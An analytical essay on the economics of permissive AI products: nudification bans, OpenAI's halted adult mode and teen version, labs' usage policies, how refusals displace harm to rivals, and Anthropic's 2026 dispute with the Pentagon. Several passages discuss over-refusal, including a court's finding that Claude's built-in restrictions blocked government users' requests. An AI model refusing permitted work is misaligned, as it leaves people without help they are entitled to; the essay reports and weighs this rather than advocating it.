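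Whether British law covers a chatbot depends heavily on how the product works. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Online Safety Act does not apply to a chatbot that doesn't let users interact with each other, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. Ofcom could investigate images shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app. It can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but only in serious cases, and it does not expect to do so routinely.

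The EU ban on AI nudification carries penalties of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. On its first day, Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten most visited undressing sites from Germany and Italy. He and a colleague tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment and six showed a nude result for free. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), the one site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. This is some evidence that the ban affects sellers within its reach.

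One day is too short to judge a law, but even perfect enforcement within the EU would leave most of the business intact, because only 6.3 million of the sites' 38 million visits in October came from there. Regulators can reach further by acting against suppliers. The European Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such tools off their services (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). A second California law, AB 621, exposes companies to penalties if they knowingly keep serving such a site after a prosecutor has warned them.

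*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for similar duties in Europe for payment providers, hosts, app stores and the companies that register web addresses. It found that one in six women in the European Parliament was depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, mostly on small, often offshore sites. The EU's strictest rules, however, apply to the largest platforms.

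Age-verification laws provide the best measurement of what happens when only some sellers obey. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in American states that had passed these laws with searches in other states. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest that did not comply rose by 48 per cent and searches for software that disguises a user's location rose by 24 per cent. These results show that a law can send a good deal of business to the least careful seller, though not that nearly everyone moved, because the percentages have different starting points.

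Enforcement against careless sellers can reduce their advantage. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000, mostly for having no age checks, and announced that the site had since introduced them. Later that month Ofcom began investigating whether Pornhub's age checks were adequate.

### How permissiveness attracts expensive users

A seller known for few limits attracts people other assistants have refused. Most of them want something harmless, but the few who intend serious harm have the strongest reason to switch, since no mainstream assistant will help them. The permissive seller can therefore have a much higher share of dangerous users than its rivals.

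Suppose a mainstream assistant has ten million users, 100 of whom will each cause $20,000 in legal fees and damages this year. The total is $2 million, or 20 cents per user. A permissive assistant then launches and attracts 100,000 customers, including 50 of those 100. Its legal costs are $1 million, or $10 per customer, 50 times the mainstream assistant's figure. The seller in the worked example kept $60 a year from each customer, so it could still make a profit after paying that $10. If each dangerous user cost $120,000 instead, legal costs would take the full $60.

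The seller can't solve this by raising its price, because ordinary customers can switch to other assistants and would leave first. The remaining customers would be more dangerous on average. Economists call this adverse selection. Insurers face it too when premiums rise and their healthiest customers cancel. Banks and investors may add to the problem by judging a permissive seller by its worst users.

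Keeping a few limits, as Abliteration and Venice both do, works better than having none. These limits exclude the users who cost a company the most and drive away few others. This is one reason to expect that established "uncensored" companies will usually be less permissive than they advertise.

Liability deters only sellers that have something to lose. A company with a known address, staff and savings has to take a $1 million claim seriously. But an anonymous developer can close a site and open another under a new name, and a victim may never find out whom to sue. Stricter liability could therefore leave the worst requests to the sellers least able to compensate victims, unless the law also applies to the companies that serve those sellers.

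### Where the gatekeepers' power ends

Payment companies, app stores and governments have most clearly succeeded in restricting sexual images of real people, but only at companies with a business to protect. Civitai banned these images to get its card payments back, and X restricted them under pressure from governments. Neither change removed them from the web. Card networks and app stores have made erotica about fictional adults more expensive to sell and harder to find, but many sellers still offer it.

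Political assistants face very few obstacles, since the law permits them and the main app stores carry Grok. Security testers can buy an altered model from a company in Palo Alto. But people who sell help with serious crime have to advertise in places like hacking forums and avoid ordinary banks, which keeps away customers who fear fraud or arrest.

A model that runs on the user's own computer avoids most of these controls. Nobody has to process a monthly payment, approve an app or rent out a server, and no company has a record of the conversation. A regulator can press a host to delete the model file, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. Criminal law still applies to the user. In Britain, someone who makes a sexual image of a neighbour now commits an offence even if he never shares it, though the police would first have to learn that the image exists.

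## Why large labs offer or decline a permissive version

OpenAI announced that it would sell erotica to adults, postponed the launch twice and then shelved it. No card network, app store or court had stopped the company. Large labs could serve people who want fewer restrictions better than other sellers could, because they have the strongest models and already have millions of customers. When they decline, they leave those people to sellers with weaker products.

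### Four ways to sell one model

A lab with a good model can keep one strict product, loosen it for everyone, sell a separate permissive mode, or let the businesses that build on the model change its defaults.

| Option | Revenue gained | Sales taken from the main product | Harm to the shared brand | Training and age checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strict product | None, and some users leave over refusals | None | Low, apart from a reputation for preaching | Lowest |
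| Looser rules for everyone | Keeps people whom over-refusal annoys | None | May put off schools, parents and employers | Some retraining, and children get the looser version unless the lab checks ages |
| Separate permissive mode | Subscriptions from people who want what the main product declines | Depends on price, since a cheaper mode tempts existing subscribers | High, because both products carry one name | Highest, with two sets of limits and a reliable age check |
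| Businesses change the defaults | Fees from specialist companies | Some users leave the lab's own app for a customer's | Lower, because the customer's name is on the product | The business customer bears much of it |

The harm to the brand can easily outweigh everything else. Take an invented lab with 20 million subscribers, each of whom leaves it $10 a month after computing costs, or $2.4 billion a year in total. It launches a separate adult plan:

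- One million new subscribers bring in $120 million a year.
- Half a million existing subscribers move to the adult plan, which is cheaper. The lab loses $5 a month on each, or $30 million a year.
- Training and age checks cost $20 million a year.

The lab gains $70 million, but losing 2.9 per cent of its main business to bad publicity would cancel that gain. A rival with only 200,000 subscribers risks much less. If it attracted the same million newcomers and lost all its original customers, it would still be $76 million a year better off. Companies with more ordinary business therefore have stronger reasons to decline, and permissive products tend to come from companies with little to lose. xAI fits this pattern fairly well. It had few business customers when it gave Grok sexualised companions, and its parent now lists Grok's permissive modes as a reputational risk.

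Selling a model through other businesses gives a lab some distance from what the model writes, but doesn't fully protect the lab. Many players of AI Dungeon, which ran on GPT-3, may never have heard of the model, yet OpenAI still changed its policy in 2021 over stories that sexualised children.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI began changing its written rules to allow erotica well before it announced a product. Brown (2024) reported in May that the company banned all material unsuitable for a professional setting but had signalled in draft guidance that it might relax the ban. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, then allowed erotica in suitable contexts. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the company's stated aim, "to maximize freedom for our users". The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up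 mode"* described the wider change as a move away from extreme caution on sensitive subjects.

OpenAI presented this as a retreat from "AI paternalism", but it also had commercial reasons. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had probably seen strong demand and might be trying to win users from specialist services such as Replika. The investment firm Ark Invest estimated that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5 per cent of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5 per cent a year earlier.

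In October 2025, Altman announced erotica for verified adults, which OpenAI planned to launch that December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, then said that "adult mode" would arrive in early 2026, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. OpenAI delayed the launch again in March so that staff could work on higher priorities, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely.

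OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed Adult Mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. One member warned that the company could create a "sexy suicide coach". The board worried mainly that explicit chats could deepen users' emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among its main business risks in a document for investors the same week.

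The age check was not good enough either. OpenAI planned to estimate ages from how people used ChatGPT instead of demanding identity documents from everyone. The Decoder reports that the system took minors for adults in about 12 per cent of cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10 per cent, without separating minors taken for adults from adults taken for minors. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at 12 per cent the system would have treated 12 million of them as adults. If only one in a hundred of those had asked for erotica, that would be 120,000 children. OpenAI could have required stronger proof of age, but some people will not show an identity card to read erotica.

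Retraining was also harder than expected. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added such material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Hobbyists can easily make uncensored derivatives because they only have to remove refusals. Their method was of little use to OpenAI, which needed a model that would write one kind of sexual scene and reliably decline another, for a very large number of people who would test the boundary.

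Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for adult mode, a product with "relatively small upside", and preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with tools for programmers. Venice later reported revenue of a little over $70 million a year from its whole business, which supports the investors' view that the upside was small. Some employees also doubted that adult mode served the company's mission. In the week OpenAI shelved it, the company also closed its video app Sora, and Disney withdrew a planned investment of $1 billion, about 14 times Venice's annual revenue.

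Most of this account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, so outsiders can't tell which objection was decisive. OpenAI also closed Sora, which suggests that it was cutting back on consumer projects generally. Adult mode might have survived in a year with less pressure to cut back, or with a better age check.

OpenAI says it wants long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides whether to release an adult-content option for ChatGPT. In September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica. OpenAI, the lab with the largest audience, had announced a product for this niche but had not released it, even though an established lab can often fill a niche before a newcomer does.

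### ChatGPT for Teens

Five months after halting adult mode, OpenAI began rolling out a more restricted version, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. Users get it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the age-prediction system judges them to be under 18, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). This version should not use romantic language, call itself a friend, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take breaks, and they or their parents can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable. The rules build on principles for users under 18 that OpenAI added to its Model Spec in December 2025 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

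A stricter mode is much easier to offer than a permissive one because mistakes about age do less harm. If the system takes a 15-year-old for an adult, the child gets ordinary ChatGPT, as before. If it takes an adult for a child, the adult is annoyed and can prove their age. With adult mode, mistaking a child for an adult would have given the child pornography. An error rate that was unacceptable in March could therefore be tolerable in August, even if the system had not improved.

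The stricter version also has to work. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas, reports Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Some of the promised safeguards did not work as OpenAI had described, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. A lab that advertises a safe version invites people to test it, and a failure may harm the brand more than making no promise would have.

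The technology writer Mike Elgan argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. His argument is strongest for design choices that few adults would miss, such as a chatbot that professes feelings. It is weaker for graphic violence or frank talk about drugs, which adults have a fair claim to decide about for themselves. Common Sense Media's findings suggest that OpenAI cannot switch these behaviours off as easily as Elgan supposes.

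### What the labs' rules allow

OpenAI's current rules for customers are looser on sexual content than ChatGPT is. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid sexual violence, intimate content without consent, anything that sexualises people under 18, and exposing minors to sexual material. They contain no general ban on sexual content about consenting adults. ChatGPT can still decline to write it, because the policies govern what people may do with OpenAI's services and don't guarantee that a model will fulfil every request they allow.

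On other subjects the policies mainly restrict uses, not topics. They forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, but not political argument or satire. A security tester may not use OpenAI's models for malicious hacking or to break into someone else's system. Nobody may build a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. But OpenAI can exempt a chosen partner from some rules, with conditions. This is a very narrow form of permissive product, in which the lab knows the buyer, can write a contract and doesn't have to advertise a looser assistant to the public.

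Within those policies, the Model Spec determines what businesses and users can change. In OpenAI's example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking for an insulting comic "roast", but no request overrides the rule against helping to build a bomb. Under the Spec, a model should also help plan a tobacco company without asking the founder to justify it ethically. OpenAI says it limits intellectual freedom only where it thinks a rule is necessary for everyone. But one of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate", which means protecting its standing with governments and the public.

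OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged, with OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. He thinks the Spec still consists of rules for action, and that the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, grown.

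The other large labs have drawn the line on sex in different places:

- Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 barred sexually explicit content, including erotic chat. A business could therefore have Claude describe violence in a novel, but not run an erotic companion on it.
- Google's policy of December 2024 barred material made for pornography or sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for art and education. Developers could adjust some of its filters, including the one for sexual content, but not its protections for children.
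- xAI's policy of January 2025 forbade pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, and left erotica about invented adults alone.
- Meta's internal standards allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children until August 2025, when Reuters asked about the passage and Meta removed it.

Companies revise such rules often, so these differences may have narrowed or grown since. The differences match the labs' businesses fairly well. Anthropic, whose revenue comes largely from companies and programmers, had the strictest rule, and xAI, which risked offending the fewest business customers, had the loosest. The labs' written positions on politics are closer together. Both Anthropic and xAI have told their assistants to avoid taking sides, although Grok has often taken them anyway.

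OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its control over companies that offer its models to others. Since November, services have needed its approval to give third parties direct access to the models. This could affect services like Venice, which offers OpenAI's models alongside uncensored ones. OpenAI also forbids customers to train substitutes on its models' answers because, it says, such training can transfer the models' abilities without their safeguards.

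### Advertising, subscriptions and strictness

How a company earns its money affects how strict it wants to be. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models a social network that charges either advertisers, who pay a fixed sum for each user, or the users themselves. Users are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (the mildest posts) to 1 (the most extreme). A user at x gets αx from posting, because people with extreme opinions tend to enjoy expressing them more. Reading is worth v, minus some displeasure for every post more extreme than the user's own.

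The network deletes everything above a cut-off y, and the people whose posts it deletes leave. If everyone between x and y stays, a user at x gets

U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²)/2.

Users stay if this is at least zero, or at least the subscription price if there is one.

Suppose α is 0.1 and v is 0.24. Without moderation, only 37 per cent of people join, because extreme posts drive away the mild users. An advertising-funded network does best with a cut-off of √(2v), or 0.69. It loses the most extreme 31 per cent of people, but everyone else joins, so its audience nearly doubles. A subscription network chooses a stricter cut-off of √(2v/3), or 0.40, and charges 2v/3, or 0.16. It has fewer users than the advertising-funded one, but they will pay for a milder feed.

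When people care much more about posting than reading, the subscription network becomes more extreme than the free one. At α = 0.8, neither network moderates at all. The free network keeps 72 per cent of people, while the subscription network's price drives out milder users and leaves only the most extreme 34 per cent. Charging users therefore tends to produce either very strict or very permissive networks.

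Liu and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from 103 social networks. Those funded by advertising tended to have looser moderation policies, although the only two that did no moderation relied on subscriptions. The model also predicts that a subscription network always gains from a better filter, while one funded by advertising may have no incentive to improve its filter. A weaker filter misses enough extreme posts that the users who write them stay, and advertisers pay to reach those users too.

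Much of this does not carry over to assistants, because a private answer has no other readers. One person's erotic story does not spoil ChatGPT for anyone else. If nobody minds what others read, the network in the model has no reason to moderate, and an assistant's limits must come from other sources, such as the law, the lab's own values or business customers' worries about the brand. Publicity can partly replace direct exposure, since a customer who never sees an offensive answer may still read about it in a newspaper. Grok's altered photographs on X were an exception, because they appeared in public and other users had to look at them.

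Advertisers in the model also care only about the number of users. In practice many of them avoid sexual or violent material, which gives a lab that sells advertising a reason to be strict. The model's distinction between earning money from the number of users and charging them directly still applies. A small group that badly wants a permissive assistant adds little advertising revenue but may pay a lot for a subscription. Character.AI earned about 21 cents a month per user from advertising, so one subscriber paying $20 a month would bring in as much as 95 of those users. OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. If it keeps to that, its source of revenue should affect which products it offers more than how they answer.

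### Who pays for safety when businesses build on a model

When a lab sells through other businesses, they share the cost of making the product safe and the damage when it fails. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one lab that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves money, but it occasionally causes an accident, such as giving a customer bad legal advice. The game has four stages:

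1. The lab decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee.
3. Each firm decides how much training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where k is the number of training examples the firm adds and n is the number the lab uses. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the lab's general examples suit the firm's work less well. The term b measures how much accidents cost a firm when training is poor, and β measures how quickly training reduces that cost. Each firm has a target for the total k + n^ρ, given by k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of an example and A measures how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise. The firm adds only enough examples to reach this target, so it trains less when the lab trains more, but the total never falls.

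Competition raises that target. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. Competition multiplies A by (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) relative to the level that would maximise the firms' joint profit, where m is the number of firms and γ runs from 0 to 1 as their products become more alike. With five firms, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, each firm aims for about 53 per cent more safety training than would maximise joint profit. Adding more firms can reduce the target again, because each then earns less and has less to protect.

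The lab, by contrast, may do too little training. Its training helps every firm, but it collects only part of the benefit in fees. If the lab and the firms have equal bargaining power, the fee is a fixed subscription, ρ is 0.5 and the firms still do some training of their own, the lab uses only about a quarter of the examples that would maximise joint profit. Together the firms would pay for more, but each negotiates separately. With enough customers, the lab may still do all the training itself, because every additional firm pays it something.

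Tsoy's model has a single lab and identical firms. Accidents hurt only the firms, though an extension that makes the lab liable gives similar results. The model also assumes that the AI is not so useful that one firm could drive out the rest. It excludes catastrophic risks, and its main welfare measure omits harm to consumers from accidents. More training never makes the chatbot less useful in the model, so over-refusal cannot arise. The model therefore explains how reliably a firm's assistant stays within its limits, but not how strict those limits are.

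Sellers of permissive products choose different limits. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot insults someone, so its b is high. A seller of uncensored role-play loses few customers when its model writes something shocking, so the same formula gives it a much lower target for safety training. Fines would raise b for such a seller if a regulator could find it and make it pay.

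## What one lab's refusal changes when rivals can supply

When a lab declines a request, the user may take it to a seller with lower standards. Whether the refusal still does any good depends on how much of the declined use moves to such sellers and how much harm that use does there.

### Counting displaced harm

Suppose a lab declines Q uses, each of which would have done harm h. A share d, the displacement rate, moves to a rival, where each use does harm h'. The refusal prevents Qh and the rival's supply brings back Qdh', so total harm falls by

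Q(h − d·h').

Suppose a lab refuses 100 uses (Q) that would each do 1 unit of harm (h), and 60% of them (d) move to a rival. If the rival's model is weaker and does half as much harm per use (h' = 0.5), the 60 displaced uses do 30 units of harm, so the refusal prevents 70. If the rival has no safeguards and each use does twice the harm (h' = 2), the 60 uses do 120 units, 20 more than if the lab had not refused.

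A lab's refusal can reduce harm even if most of the use moves to a rival. If 90 per cent of the use moves, and each use does 90 per cent as much harm as before, then 81 per cent of the original harm remains and the refusal has prevented 19 per cent. People who say that restraint changes nothing usually assume that all of the use moves (d = 1) and that each use does just as much harm at the rival (h' = h).

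The uses that move to another supplier may also differ from the ones that cease. Suppose 90 of the 100 uses are harmless and the other ten do 10 units of harm each, so the average is still 1. All ten harmful users are determined and find another supplier, as do 50 of the harmless ones. The displacement rate is 0.6, as before, but the refusal has prevented none of the harm. It stopped only 40 harmless users, whose lost benefit the formula does not count. Even an accurate survey of how many people switch could therefore give a badly wrong idea of what a refusal achieves.

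Five things mainly determine d and h':

| Feature of the substitute | Effect on d | Effect on h' |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | Falls, as casual users give up | May rise, if those who pay are the most determined |
| More effort to find or install | Falls, especially for impulsive use | May rise for the same reason |
| Less ability | Falls, if users notice | Falls where harm requires skill, but wrong answers can hurt the user |
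| Weaker safeguards | May rise, since fewer requests fail | Rises |
| Later arrival | Zero until the substitute exists | Falls if defenders use the time |

### Close and distant substitutes

Erotic fiction about adults has very close substitutes, but h is small, so refusing it would prevent little harm even if nobody switched. Children are the exception, because some replacement companion sites have weaker age checks than the services that turned minors away. For a child who switches, h' may well be larger than h.

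Political satire is even easier to get after a refusal. A user can often reword the request or ask another mainstream assistant, so the refusal does almost nothing except annoy him.

When a lab refuses to help a nurse or a security tester, the main loss is usually the good the answer would have done. A tester who switches to a weaker model finds fewer vulnerabilities, and so does an intruder. The refusal helps only if it hinders intruders more than defenders, which is doubtful when defenders obey the rules and intruders don't.

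Sexualised images of real people show how much the effort of switching tools can matter. Sites that digitally undress people in photographs were available when Grok offered its image tools on X, so a determined abuser could have used one. But many of the people who asked Grok in a short reply under a stranger's photograph would probably not have looked for such a site, uploaded the picture and posted the result. For these users d was probably well below 1, and a refusal by Grok would have prevented real harm.

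Rival models are the poorest substitutes for a leading model when the crime is difficult. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If the leading model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, the attack works about 60 per cent of the time. With a model that gets each step right 85 per cent of the time, it works only about 20 per cent of the time. Even if every attacker moves to the weaker model, the leading lab's refusal prevents about two thirds of the harm until open models catch up.

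### The chemist who could be replaced

Philosophers argued about this before anyone sold an AI assistant. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will pursue the research with greater zeal. In the formula, d is 1 and h' is greater than h, so George does more harm by refusing.

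Williams does not dispute that George's refusal leads to a worse outcome, but he objects to a morality that makes George as responsible for what his replacement would do as for what he does himself. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life. If he must drop it whenever, given other people's plans, doing so would lead to a better outcome, his actions no longer express his own convictions, and Williams calls this an attack on his integrity. A critic can answer that the people the weapons kill will suffer for George's integrity. That answer is much stronger if the zealous replacement is certain to exist than if his existence is a guess.

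Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), was more sympathetic to counting consequences but thought people excused themselves too easily. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Before the next raid they have moral doubts, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry again. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The same reasoning applies to a lab whose model adds slightly to a large amount of fraud. It does not settle George's case, in which somebody else would supply everything he withheld.

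In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, whether or not their own contribution makes a difference. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, where hundreds of planes took part and a single crew's bombs hardly affected the result. By this standard, a company that builds a tool for undressing people in photographs shares in the wrong even if ten other tools exist. It is less clear how the standard applies to the maker of a general assistant that somebody misuses, since the maker did not intend to take part in the misuse.

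Others reply that a small chance of making a large difference can matter a great deal. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), considers a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so each purchase adds an average of one chicken to the butcher's orders. Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have so much slack that the chance of triggering an order may be far smaller than Kagan assumes.

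Budolfson's objection is weaker for labs than for shoppers because there are few labs. Suppose five labs could supply some dangerous service, and one supplier would be enough to meet all the demand. One lab's refusal then matters only if the other four also refuse. If each of them independently refuses with probability 0.9, there is about a 66 per cent chance that all four refuse. If each refuses with probability 0.5, the chance is about 6 per cent, which is low but not negligible when the service could cause a billion dollars of damage. Labs also watch one another, so a refusal matters more than this calculation implies if it makes the others more likely to refuse, and less if it tempts a rival into the market.

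### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the United States Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude. It made the older chemist's argument to Anthropic, saying that other suppliers would accept its terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar term into every contract for AI services.

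Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In an argument close to Williams's, Anthropic also said that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

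The department had a practical objection. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said it was often unclear what the two categories covered. The official thought it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude block some uses unexpectedly.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. Three days later President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the government to spying or sabotage. He gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

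OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work the same day. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the contract is meant to rule out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters, and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. It argues that this arrangement protects its limits better than Anthropic's earlier contract protected Anthropic's. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor technically enforce its usage policy.

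However, the wording on weapons is looser than Anthropic's. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

By 1 May the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Google's agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. Outsiders can't compare the contracts properly, because the department has released no meaningful information about their guardrails, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).

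A document released in September suggests that the department wanted a model that would rarely refuse, as well as contractual permission. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the document, a version of OpenAI's contract, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

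Replacing Claude took longer than six months. In March the department's chief AI officer said the department would need more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American explained that engineers had to remove each connection separately and that any new model had to pass security reviews before it reached a classified system. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

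Michael was defending his own department's decision, so his praise for the replacements is weak evidence. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the department's unclassified AI platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so we can learn little about the models from the comparison.

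The 90 per cent covers work that Anthropic was willing to go on doing, such as summarising information, and that the department moved because it wanted a supplier without Anthropic's conditions. It therefore doesn't measure the displacement rate, d, for the uses that Anthropic declined. Nobody outside the government knows whether the department wanted either forbidden use, or whether another company's model now carries it out. For those uses, d could be low if OpenAI's limits hold in practice, even though nearly all of the business went elsewhere, or close to 1 if "lawful" turns out to cover them.

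The courts have disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain label issued under a different law. The majority found ample support for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, partly because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

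On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Meanwhile, the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

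### Whether permissive rivals pull the others down

One prediction is that permissive rivals lead every lab to loosen its limits, because each lab that relaxes them to win back customers puts pressure on the next. The opposite prediction is that customers sort themselves. Permissive sellers attract the people who mind refusals most, and the other labs keep customers who are content with stricter limits or prefer them.

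Suppose a lab has lost 3 per cent of its customers because of refusals, and loosening its limits would bring them back but drive away another 5 per cent, mostly businesses. The lab would stay strict. But it would loosen its limits if a single buyer that provides 30 per cent of its revenue insisted on it. This may be why the consumer and military markets look so different. Ordinary users have chosen the assistants that suit them, and OpenAI shelved its adult mode although smaller companies were selling erotica. The Pentagon demanded the same broad permission from every supplier, and companies that wanted its business had to accept or negotiate exceptions.

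Even there, refusing brought Anthropic some customers. The Decoder reported that users who disliked OpenAI's deal pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to first place in Apple's App Store. But a high download ranking can be brief, and Anthropic told the appeals court that the label put contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars at risk.

Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), explain why a permissive newcomer can enter against a much larger company. In their model, companies train on a mix of examples, some that improve performance and some that improve safety. An established company must meet a high safety standard to protect its reputation, while a newcomer attracts less attention and can meet a lower one. Users choose the AI model that performs better. Because safety and performance partly conflict, the established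 company can't reduce its error below a certain level however much data it has, so a newcomer can match its performance with a limited amount.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much the gap between the two standards matters. Let a model's error be s + 1/√N, where s is the performance lost to safety and N is the number of training examples. An established company with unlimited data and s = 0.10 has an error of 0.10. A newcomer with no safety requirement matches it with 100 examples. If the newcomer must also accept s = 0.09, it needs 10,000. Putting similar pressure on newcomers therefore makes entry much harder, which protects the established company from both safe and dangerous competitors.

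Safety standards are fixed in this model, so it explains why permissive sellers appear but not whether other sellers then loosen their standards. It also assumes that safety always reduces performance on the tasks users care about, which is true when an assistant declines a request but not necessarily otherwise.

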